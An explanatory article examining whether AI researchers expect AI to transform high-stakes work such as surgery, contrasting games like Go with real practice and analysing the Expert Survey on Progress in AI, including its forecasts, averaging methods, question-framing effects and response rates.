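# Do AI researchers expect AI to transform high-stakes human work? Surveys, forecasts and economic evidence

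## The claim, and the terms used to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the attempt to build computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence. For decades its most famous results came from games. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. A common claim is that AI researchers, as a community, expect AI to go well beyond games and transform a wide range of human practices, including medicine, law, science, driving and other work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

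Some prominent researchers expect AI to transform high-stakes human work. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental work, will be "the most profound technology ever invented". But a founder writing on his company's website has reason to be optimistic, and one person's prediction doesn't show what researchers in general expect.

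The claim is also loosely worded. A researcher might expect that engineers could build a machine able to operate on patients, that hospitals will let it operate, or that surgery will become cheaper and safer once they do. Evidence for one of these predictions may not support another. Surgery is a useful example because, unlike the game of Go, it is a high-stakes practice, meaning an established human activity in which errors seriously harm people and someone is held responsible for them.

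### Games as test beds

Go has fixed rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. Dean (2026), who teaches machine learning at Cornell, argues in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the game's only technical problem is therefore its size. A game lasts about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, which gives a tree of some 10³⁶⁰ positions, far too many for any computer to list.

DeepMind's engineers got around this by having the program practise. They first trained a neural network to imitate about 30 million moves by strong human players. The network then played over a million games against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training procedure made its choices more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. The engineers used another 30 million games of self-play to train a second network to estimate from a board position who will win. In a match, AlphaGo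 searched a limited number of moves ahead, using one network to suggest moves and the other to score the resulting positions. Every game of self-play has a loser, so the program lost tens of millions of times before the match in Seoul without harming anyone.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) lists the advantages of using games to test machine intelligence: short and unambiguous rules, a score that serves as a ready-made measure of success, low cost, and speed, since a computer can play simple board games millions of times a second. The paper also quotes a definition by the game scholar Jesper Juul in which a game's consequences are "optional and negotiable", and leaves that clause out when adapting the definition for testing machines. The clause makes no difference to a program's score, but it matters greatly in work such as surgery, where the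 consequences are not optional.

Laboratories also used games because they engage the public, give legislators and investors a clear demonstration, and keep real-world risks low, as Cook (2021) points out in *The Social Responsibility of Game AI*. The results surprised specialists in computer games, who had thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away, according to Plaat (2026) in *Learning to Play*. Programs are now so far ahead at Go that the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start to beat the program KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. Even with that advantage, people in the Go world would have counted a single win as a success, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

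Some people who liked games as tests of AI still doubted how much results in games tell us about other work. Board games exercise only a very narrow range of human thinking skills, according to *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016). Schaul and colleagues recall that researchers once expected serious progress on chess to yield techniques for real-world problems, but say that it did not ("well, no").

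Hassabis sees a much more direct link between AlphaGo and science. In his account, the victory in Seoul showed that the technology was ready for science, and the first great result was AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Dean doubts that AlphaFold takes its ideas from AlphaGo at all. The descendants that Dean does recognise improved such things as video compression, chip layout and sorting routines by about 4 to 30 per cent, and one of them proves olympiad mathematics problems. These are real uses outside games, but the problems resemble games in the respects that matter most here, because a computer can score each attempt automatically and a bad attempt does almost no harm.

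### What a surgeon's work adds

Success in surgery or law is harder to judge than success in a game of Go, which a program either wins or loses. A surgical patient may survive but walk badly, or recover fully from an operation that a second surgeon would have advised against, and the patient's own view of which risks were worth taking also matters. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that predicts AI will spread slowly, contrasts sorting legal requests by area of law, which has clear right answers, with preparing a legal filing, where reasonable people disagree about strategy. Automating filings would change the profession far more, but performance on them is harder to test. For this reason, the essay gives little weight to the report that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates on the bar exam.

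A Go program can also get plenty of practice with rare cases, because a position that arises once in ten thousand games will arise about three thousand times in 30 million. A surgeon may retire without ever seeing a complication that rare, and cannot repeat the operation to see what would have happened. Limits on practice also slowed the development of self-driving cars. They improved through a loop much like self-play, in which better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, this took over two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

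Testing a tool in advance does not reliably show how it will perform in use. Epic, which makes hospital records software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals, according to the same essay, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had already made. A Go program avoids this particular mistake because it practises on the same game it will play.

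The last difference is accountability, which has little to do with skill. A Go program that blunders loses a game, but when an operation goes wrong, the patient or the family can ask who decided what, and a hospital, a regulator or a court may require an answer. Even if a machine could operate better than a surgeon, somebody would still have to settle who gives that answer before the machine is used, and patients would have to trust the arrangement enough to consent to surgery.

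This contrast can be overstated. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn this by doing real tasks inside real organisations. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asks in reply whether systems might do most of their learning on games, code and simulations, then apply those skills in fields where data are scarce. If they can, a shortage of practice operations matters much less, though the question of who is responsible for the patient would remain.

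### Feasibility, adoption and economic effect

Feasibility is whether someone could build an AI system able to do a task, even if no one uses it. Adoption is the use of AI for that task by people and organisations. Economic effect is the resulting change in output, prices, wages or jobs.

Go shows the difference between feasibility, adoption and economic effect. Superhuman play has been feasible since 2016. Adoption is partial, because professionals study the programs' moves but people still compete with people, and Shin earned 250 million won from his match against KataGo. The effect on any country's output must be close to zero.

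Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that removes gallbladders better than the best surgeon. That establishes feasibility for one operation, but hospitals might still not use the machine because the regulator wants years of trials, insurers will not cover it, or patients refuse. Even if every hospital buys one, hospitals will treat no more patients per employee than before if the law requires a surgeon to stand beside it and the supply of nurses and recovery beds already limited the number of operations. Fewer patients might die, but productivity figures might barely reflect this enormous benefit.

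Adoption can also run ahead of feasibility. Hospitals used the sepsis tool although it could not do its job.

Electricity is the usual historical example of the gap between use and effect. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, electric power spread with little visible effect on productivity statistics. The gains came once factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they organised and hired workers. The number of users would have been a poor guide to when that would happen, and the same caution applies to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts the rapid uptake of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which reached 100 million users within two months, with the slower process of integrating AI deeply into the economy.

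How long these gaps will last is one of the main disputes in the field. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that they will last decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists. Those who expect rapid spread argue that a sufficiently capable system, unlike a dynamo, could adapt itself to each organisation and solve the problems of its own introduction. That argument is stronger when the obstacle is know-how, such as fitting a new tool into a hospital's routines, than when it is permission. The history of electricity supports sceptics less than it first appears to, because the slow start was followed by a very large change.

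### What counts as transformative

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) collects four earlier definitions of "transformative" AI. One requires a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, another long-term impacts as profound as those of the industrial revolution, and a third radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. The loosest covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task without reaching superintelligence. A researcher could consistently expect AI to be transformative in the loosest sense but not in the most demanding one.

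Their own proposal starts from change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They then grade such change by breadth and by extremity:

| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain or sector | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society, usually with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
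| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress and well-being themselves, to an extreme degree | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

If machines took over operating theatres and medical schools stopped training surgeons, surgery would have changed at the narrow level. The claim about AI researchers covers a wide range of practices, so it requires broader change, comparable to the effect of electricity. It does not require an industrial revolution, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone doubt any technology has ever produced alone.

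All three levels of the scheme refer to AI with the *potential* to bring about such change, so a machine surgeon that no hospital ever used could still qualify. Two researchers who both call AI "transformative", the middle level, may also expect very different futures. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay, for example, calls electricity both transformative and "normal", and on that basis predicts slow change and continued human control.

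### Four measures, and what the evidence can test

Two terms that recur in the evidence come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts' repeated survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which engineers could build machines to perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

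In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They count an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in under a year if it chose to. They also tell respondents to disregard any part of a job in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Surgeon is one of the occupations they name, and a respondent who follows the instructions will disregard patients' wish to have a human in charge, even though that wish accounts for a good part of the difference between surgery and a game such as Go.

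The other two terms come from economics. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI is judged able to do or to speed up considerably. A surgeon's letters and notes might count towards it even if the operation did not. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and is the usual measure of technology's contribution to growth.

Surveys of researchers bear most directly on the claim because it concerns what researchers expect. If the questions are about feasibility, though, even a unanimous answer would not settle whether AI will be adopted. Opinion surveys and interviews can reveal hopes and reservations that questions about dates miss. None of these sources can show that the expectations are correct. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the relevant non-technical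 forces. Researchers can test that concern by comparing old forecasts with later events, or by asking panels to forecast repeatedly and scoring their answers as the dates pass.

Evidence of adoption has to come from the hospitals, courts, roads and weather offices where AI would be used. Exposure studies and economic models estimate what AI could do to jobs and growth if their assumptions about its use hold. Productivity and employment data show its effects so far, but a small effect now can precede a large one later. Factories that bought electric motors, for example, saw large gains only after they moved their machines.

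## What large surveys of AI researchers forecast for games, tasks and jobs

Surveys about human-level machines predate computers' victories over champions in chess and Go. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take to build a machine with adult human intelligence. One per cent answered ten years, and a quarter answered more than fifty. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never".

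### Surveys from 2012 to 2019

Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe these polls in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and add a larger one. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people, and 170 replied. They asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer was 2040.

People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 72 of the 170 replies, so they strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. Most of them believed the field should be pursuing it, and their own median was also 2040. The 29 respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors gave a median of 2050, as did members of a Greek AI society. Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI gave 2048. The mean of all the answers was later, at 2081, because some people named dates centuries away.

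In 2016, Katja Grace and four co-authors ran the first ESPAI, which surveyed a better-defined population, researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results from the 352 who took part. As a group, they gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061. This is two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's date, but HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the difference doesn't show that researchers had become more cautious.

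Some of the same team ran a separate survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). They contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and received 524 replies, 296 of them usable for the forecasts. They set a lower threshold, asking when machines would do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The forecast was still 2060. Either respondents thought the last tenth of tasks would take almost no extra time, or they paid little attention to the definition.

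Zhang and colleagues also asked people who had answered in 2016 the original HLMI question again. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the date by which they gave HLMI a 50% probability moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift could easily be due to chance. The forecasts for particular tasks changed more clearly. The date by which respondents expected AI to be able to write a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey, perhaps because language models had improved so much in between.

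### How the 2022 and 2023 rounds worked

For the second ESPAI, in the summer of 2022, the organisers contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. They received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). For the third, in October 2023, they added three more conferences and a journal, offered each participant $50, and reached 18,459 working email addresses. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 replies, or 15 per cent. These are the most recent answers in the full account that Grace and colleagues published in October 2025, so they predate three years of rapid progress.

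Each respondent estimated dates for four of the 39 tasks, which gave around 250 estimates per task. The organisers asked one part of the sample about HLMI, which concerns all tasks, and another part about FAOL, which concerns all occupations. They obtained 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

Respondents did not simply name a date. Half of them gave the number of years until they would see a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a milestone. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 for HLMI), a form of the question that produces later dates. Either way, each person supplied three points. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points, and then averaged the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that a milestone will be feasible by year *t*, the forecast of a group of *n*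 people is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

and the headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50 per cent.

An average of this kind can hide wide disagreement. Suppose half the respondents were certain that a task would be feasible by 2030 and the other half were certain that it would take until 2100. The averaged curve would reach 50 per cent in 2030, a date that half the respondents reject. "Researchers expect HLMI by 2047" therefore means that the averaged curve reaches 50 per cent in that year, and many respondents would disagree with the date.

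### Games, bounded tasks and practices

The milestones fall roughly into three groups. Seven are games, including Go, StarCraft II, poker and old Atari games. A larger number are bounded tasks with a clear end, such as translating a text, writing a short program or folding laundry. The third group consists of practices, or large parts of them, including the four occupations the organisers named (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and open-ended work such as proving new theorems.

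The table gives the year by which the 2023 respondents, as a group, gave each milestone a 50% chance of being feasible. Grace and colleagues state the number of years only for the six tasks expected last and plot most of the others on a chart, so the limits and ranges in the table are inferred from each milestone's place in their ordering. The bestseller date comes from a summary by AI Impacts.

| Milestone | Group | Even chance of feasibility |
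|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Game | By 2028 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | Game | By 2028 |
| Beat professional testers at every Atari game | Game | By about 2030 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | Game | About 2030 to 2033 |
| Translate as well as a fluent but untrained person | Bounded task | By 2028 |
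| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | Bounded task | By 2028 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Bounded task | By about 2030 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | Bounded task | About 2030 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used software | Bounded task | About 2030 to 2033 |
| Truck driver | Practice | About 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | Practice | 2040 |
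| Carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper | Practice | 2042 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | Practice | 2045 |
| Surgeon | Practice | After 2050 |
| AI researcher | Practice | After surgeon |

AI has since reached some of these milestones, a few of them long before the forecast date. The table still strongly supports part of the common claim. In 2023, researchers gave AI at least an even chance of achieving 33 of the 39 tasks within ten years, and those 33 went far beyond games.

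Go has one of the latest forecast dates among the 33 tasks, later than folding laundry and writing a bestseller, even though AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol seven years before the survey. The date is late because Grace and colleagues asked when a program could win after training on only as many games as a human champion has played. They told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. Researchers evidently thought that learning from limited practice, which surgery also requires, was harder than playing well.

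The six slowest tasks are long pieces of work that a machine would have to complete without help. Besides wiring a house, writing a machine-learning paper and proving publishable theorems, they are replicating a published machine-learning study (12 years away), working out the equations that govern a virtual world (also 12) and solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27). How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to when respondents expect machines to do it. Most adults could learn to wire a house more easily than they could write a bestseller, yet respondents put the wiring about ten years later. Language models are trained on a great deal of text, which is what a novel consists of, whereas wiring a house takes manual work in an unfamiliar building.

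Respondents also gave later dates for jobs than for the tasks that seem to make them up. They expected AI to be able to carry out a machine-learning study and write it up by 2042, but those who gave a date for the job of AI researcher put it later than surgeon, and so after 2050. They know this job better than any other on the list, and may have been thinking of parts that no single task captures, such as choosing which questions are worth asking. Some may also have been reluctant to imagine their own replacement.

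Answers to another question were consistent with this. The organisers asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, then sorted the answers into standard categories. Computing and mathematical jobs received the most mentions (91), followed by jobs in the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technical staff (56), and managers (49).

Only two of the four named occupations, truck driver and surgeon, are high-stakes practices. Respondents placed them at least 15 years apart, which is a reason not to expect AI to become capable of all high-stakes work at the same time. The organisers did not ask about judges, lawyers, nurses or weather forecasters, so for most of the practices in the common claim, the survey's only evidence comes from the questions about all tasks and all occupations.

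All of these dates are estimates of when automation would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. The 2035 date for truck drivers, for example, does not take into account whether haulage companies would be allowed to run driverless trucks, or would want to.

### How the forecasts moved between rounds

Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and the 2022 and 2023 surveys put 15 of those tasks further into the future. The dates by which researchers expected machines to be able to do the work of surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople also moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier.

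Most dates moved the other way between 2022 and 2023, with 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys moving earlier and 11 moving later. The average change was only one year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the fourteen months between the surveys. When Grace and colleagues tested the shifts among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, seven were statistically significant, all towards earlier dates. Five of the seven involve language: answering two kinds of factual question, transcribing speech, translating speech in a new language and writing a bestseller. None of the seven games moved significantly. News about language models seems to have changed researchers' forecasts mainly for language tasks.

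For the four occupations, the same tests show the forecast date moving about 22 years closer for AI researcher, about six years for surgeon and about three and a half years for retail salesperson. The date for truck driver hardly moved.

### When machines could do everything

The questions about all tasks and all occupations produced the survey's best-known numbers.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
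| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

(An appendix to the same article gives 2138 for FAOL in 2016.) The date for an even chance of HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. But the 10 per cent dates were still slightly later in 2023 than in 2016.

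In every round, respondents put the automation of all occupations more than sixty years after the automation of all tasks (HLMI). A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts differ. The forecasts for single occupations show the same inconsistency on a smaller scale. HLMI includes surgery, yet respondents gave it an even chance by 2047 and put the automation of surgeons after 2050. Anyone who cites the survey as evidence that AI will transform work has to choose between the dates for all tasks, which fall within the careers of today's medical students, and the dates for all occupations, which fall after their deaths.

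Individual answers varied widely. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), an independent reanalysis of the 2023 round, presents the raw data. Among respondents who named a year by which HLMI had an even chance of arriving, the median answer was 20 years away, and the middle 70 per cent of answers ran from 7 to 50 years. For FAOL the median was 70 years, and the middle 70 per cent ran from 20 to 200 years. When respondents were asked, in effect, whether FAOL would arrive by 2080 or 2100, they split into two groups, one almost sure that it would and the other almost sure that it would not. The date of 2116 falls between these two views, and few people in either group would have chosen it.

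Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and the earlier surveys found a gap in the same direction. Respondents' years in the field and citation counts had no significant effect.

Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines less directly. They asked each respondent how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then extended that progress at a constant rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL. This is a rough check at best, because AI can reach human level in an area such as speech recognition and still be unable to do most human work. The constant rate may also be too cautious, because 60 per cent of respondents thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their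 time there, while 17 per cent thought it had been faster in the first.

### What respondents expected AI to do to society

A few questions went beyond feasibility. In one, respondents assumed that HLMI exists and estimated the chance that global technological improvement would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answer in 2023 was 20 per cent within two years of HLMI and 80 per cent within thirty. A tenfold speed-up would satisfy even demanding definitions of "transformative", so this is the survey's most direct evidence that researchers expect transformation. But only 298 people answered, and the question sets aside when HLMI will arrive, which is what respondents disagreed about most.

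They were less sure that the result would be good. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good long-run outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Overall, 58 per cent gave such an outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, and 38 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent. The median probability was 5 per cent in all three rounds, compared with 2 per cent in the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

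The organisers also described 11 worrying scenarios and asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. These are the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" for some of them:

| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
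| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |

Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent might call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. The answers still provide evidence about adoption that the dates don't. AI can't spread false information across a country or widen inequality unless people use it, so respondents who thought these effects likely must have expected widespread use of some kind. Respondents worried more about misuse and unequal gains than about mass unemployment, which fits their late dates for the automation of all jobs. None of the 11 scenarios covered ordinary mistakes in hospitals or on the roads. The closest was biased AI making unjust situations worse, for example in hiring.

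Despite their concerns, respondents were divided over whether AI progress should slow down. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 38 per cent a faster one and 27 per cent the current one. But in 2023, 70 per cent wanted society to give higher priority to research on reducing AI's risks, up from 49 per cent in 2016.

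In high-stakes work, someone has to answer for what went wrong, so it matters whether people can find out why an AI system acted as it did. The organisers asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Of 912 respondents, 61 per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and only 20 per cent gave it better than even odds. The organisers asked another group whether at least some of the best systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, and the median answer was an even chance. Many of the researchers who expected AI to be able to drive trucks by about 2035 thus doubted that it could soon explain its decisions truthfully.

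## How far the survey answers can be trusted

Grace and colleagues calculated the HLMI date of 2047 from three numbers per respondent. They would have got a different date if they had combined the numbers or worded the question differently, or if different people had responded. Some of these changes would hardly affect the date, while others would move it by decades.

### From three answers to one date

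Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. Suppose there were only two respondents, both invented. A gives HLMI a 10 per cent chance within 3 years, 50 per cent within 10 and 90 per cent within 23. B expects everything to take about ten times as long, and answers 32, 100 and 233 years. The gamma curves that fit these answers are very close to

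*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*s*) · exp(−*t*/*s*)

where *t* is the number of years from now and *s* is 6 for A and 60 for B.

| Years from now | A (invented) | B (invented) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1% | 25% |
| 26 | 93% | 7% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The group's date is 26 years away. A is almost sure that HLMI will have arrived by then, and B is almost sure that it won't have. If B had answered 1,000 years for an even chance instead of 100, and stretched the other two answers to match, the group's date would move to 48 years away, even though B's opinion would be the same for practical purposes.

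Late answers shift the combined date less when few people give them. With eight respondents like A and two like B, the date is about 13 years away. It stays there even if those two say "never", because their curves are close to zero at 13 years either way. For the same reason, Grace and colleagues found that the exact figure made no difference when they entered "never" as 100 million years. But the date for FAOL is more like the two-person example, because respondents split into believers and disbelievers, and a modest change in the size of either group could move the date by decades.

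Adamczewski tested each step of this calculation on the 2023 data. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often cannot pass through three points, and more than 15 per cent of the fits were extremely poor. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90 per cent chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98 per cent. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point, the group forecast barely changed.

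The survey answers are hard to average. The mean of the forecast years is useless because a few answers of "never" dominate it. The mean time to an even chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. For forecasts of 1 and 10 per cent, the ordinary mean is 5.5 per cent and the geometric method gives about 3.2 per cent. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1 per cent, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5 per cent, but the geometric result drops to about 1 per cent. The geometric method doesn't work when people answer 0 or 100 per cent, as many did.

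The workable alternative is to take the median of respondents' probabilities for each year. On the real data, this gives lower probabilities at first and higher ones later, but a similar date for a 50% chance. Zhang and colleagues found much the same in their 2019 data when they took the median of each of the two numbers that define the curves. They cite evidence that their method forecasts more accurately. Adamczewski, who also chose a median, has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

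Adamczewski's more consequential step was to pool the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) with equal weight, arguing that the two are versions of one question.

| Answers and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

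Grace and colleagues published a date of 2116 for FAOL, and the recalculation gives 2110. The pooled date of 2073 is a compromise between two contradictory answers, so it is no more a settled belief than 2047 was, but pooling does remove the temptation to pick one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles citing the survey and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Adamczewski would rather report a range, together with the spread of opinion. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 at anywhere from 1 to 60 per cent.

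### Naming a year or naming a probability

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for an even chance of HLMI was 2040 when respondents named years for fixed probabilities, but 2057 when they gave probabilities for fixed years. People with settled beliefs would give the same forecast either way. The 17-year gap between the two dates is larger than the 13-year shift in the forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

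The raw answers contradict each other. Among people who named a year for an even chance of HLMI, the median was 20 years away. Among people who gave a probability for a set year, the median was 30 per cent at 20 years and reached 50 per cent only at 40 years. The organisers found the same pattern for single jobs. For retail salespeople, the median probability at 20 years was 50 per cent, but about 85 per cent of those who named a year for an even chance chose one within 20 years.

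According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asking for the year by which an event reaches a fixed probability is "logically equivalent" to asking for its probability by a fixed year, but the two forms produced different answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 survey. The researchers knew of no clear evidence about which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two, and later rounds did the same. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that the fixed-probability form shortened forecasts by 57 per cent.

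No one has firmly explained the effect. One possible explanation is that people who must give a year for 90 per cent have to imagine HLMI as nearly certain at some date, and may fit all three dates into a span that is easy to picture, while people given a list of years can assign a low probability to each without committing to a date. The effect doesn't always appear. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used both forms of the question to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have experiences such as pleasure and pain, and found no significant difference between the two forms.

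Comparisons between survey rounds are more reliable than the forecast dates themselves, because the organisers used the same mixture of question forms each time. Even the later of the two HLMI forecasts in 2023, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Researchers had therefore come to expect HLMI sooner, although the exact dates they expected remain uncertain.

### Seventy years between all tasks and all jobs

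The gap between HLMI and FAOL is four times as large, and averaging does not explain it. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 30 per cent for HLMI and 2 per cent for FAOL. The two definitions are nearly the same, and the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views before reading them.

The high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) groups reached the final question after different steps. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that people in the FAOL group first gave dates for four occupations, then named a job likely to be among the last to go and dated that too, so they had a hard case in mind when they considered all jobs together. AI Impacts reports that asking about specific jobs first "massively changes" the forecasts, from a 10 per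 cent chance at twenty years to 0.01 per cent. But the people who saw the list of jobs also answered a differently worded final question, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the order from that of the wording. A fairly simple experiment that asked some people about HLMI after the list of jobs could separate them.

If the order of the questions explains the gap between the two dates, researchers give the HLMI date before they have thought about difficult occupations. That would be a reason to give the later date more weight for surgery and law. But dwelling on the single hardest job may also lead researchers to give dates that are too late.

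Respondents may instead have read "every task" as most tasks, which would fit the similar date that Zhang and colleagues obtained with a 90 per cent threshold. The 2047 forecast would then cover most human work but might well leave out high-stakes practices.

A third possibility is that the word "occupation" made respondents think of licences, employers and patients, and so of adoption, although they were told to consider only feasibility. Even specialists have made this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If respondents read the question the same way, FAOL is partly a forecast of adoption and so is more informative than HLMI about what will happen in hospitals and courts. The date for truck drivers is some evidence against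 this, because anyone who was allowing in 2023 for regulators and the replacement of whole fleets would probably have named a year later than 2035.

Grace and colleagues also mention that only the HLMI group read an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This could explain much of the 70-year gap only if the FAOL group expected wars or other disasters to delay research by decades, and it seems unlikely that many of them did.

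We can't tell from the evidence which of these explanations is right, and small changes in definition affect answers unpredictably elsewhere too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for AI that masters only non-physical work, which is later than ESPAI's date for all work. The questions about named occupations are probably the safest to use for the claim about human practices, because surgery is an occupation and respondents at least knew which occupation they were giving a date for.

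### Who answered, and who did not

The organisers tried to reach a cross-section of the field. They wrote to every author they could find from the six venues, announced the survey in advance and sent several reminders. In a pilot, the group offered $50 replied much more often than the group offered nothing, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to limit self-selection by people with strong views about AI's dangers. Even so, 85 per cent of the researchers they reached did not take part.

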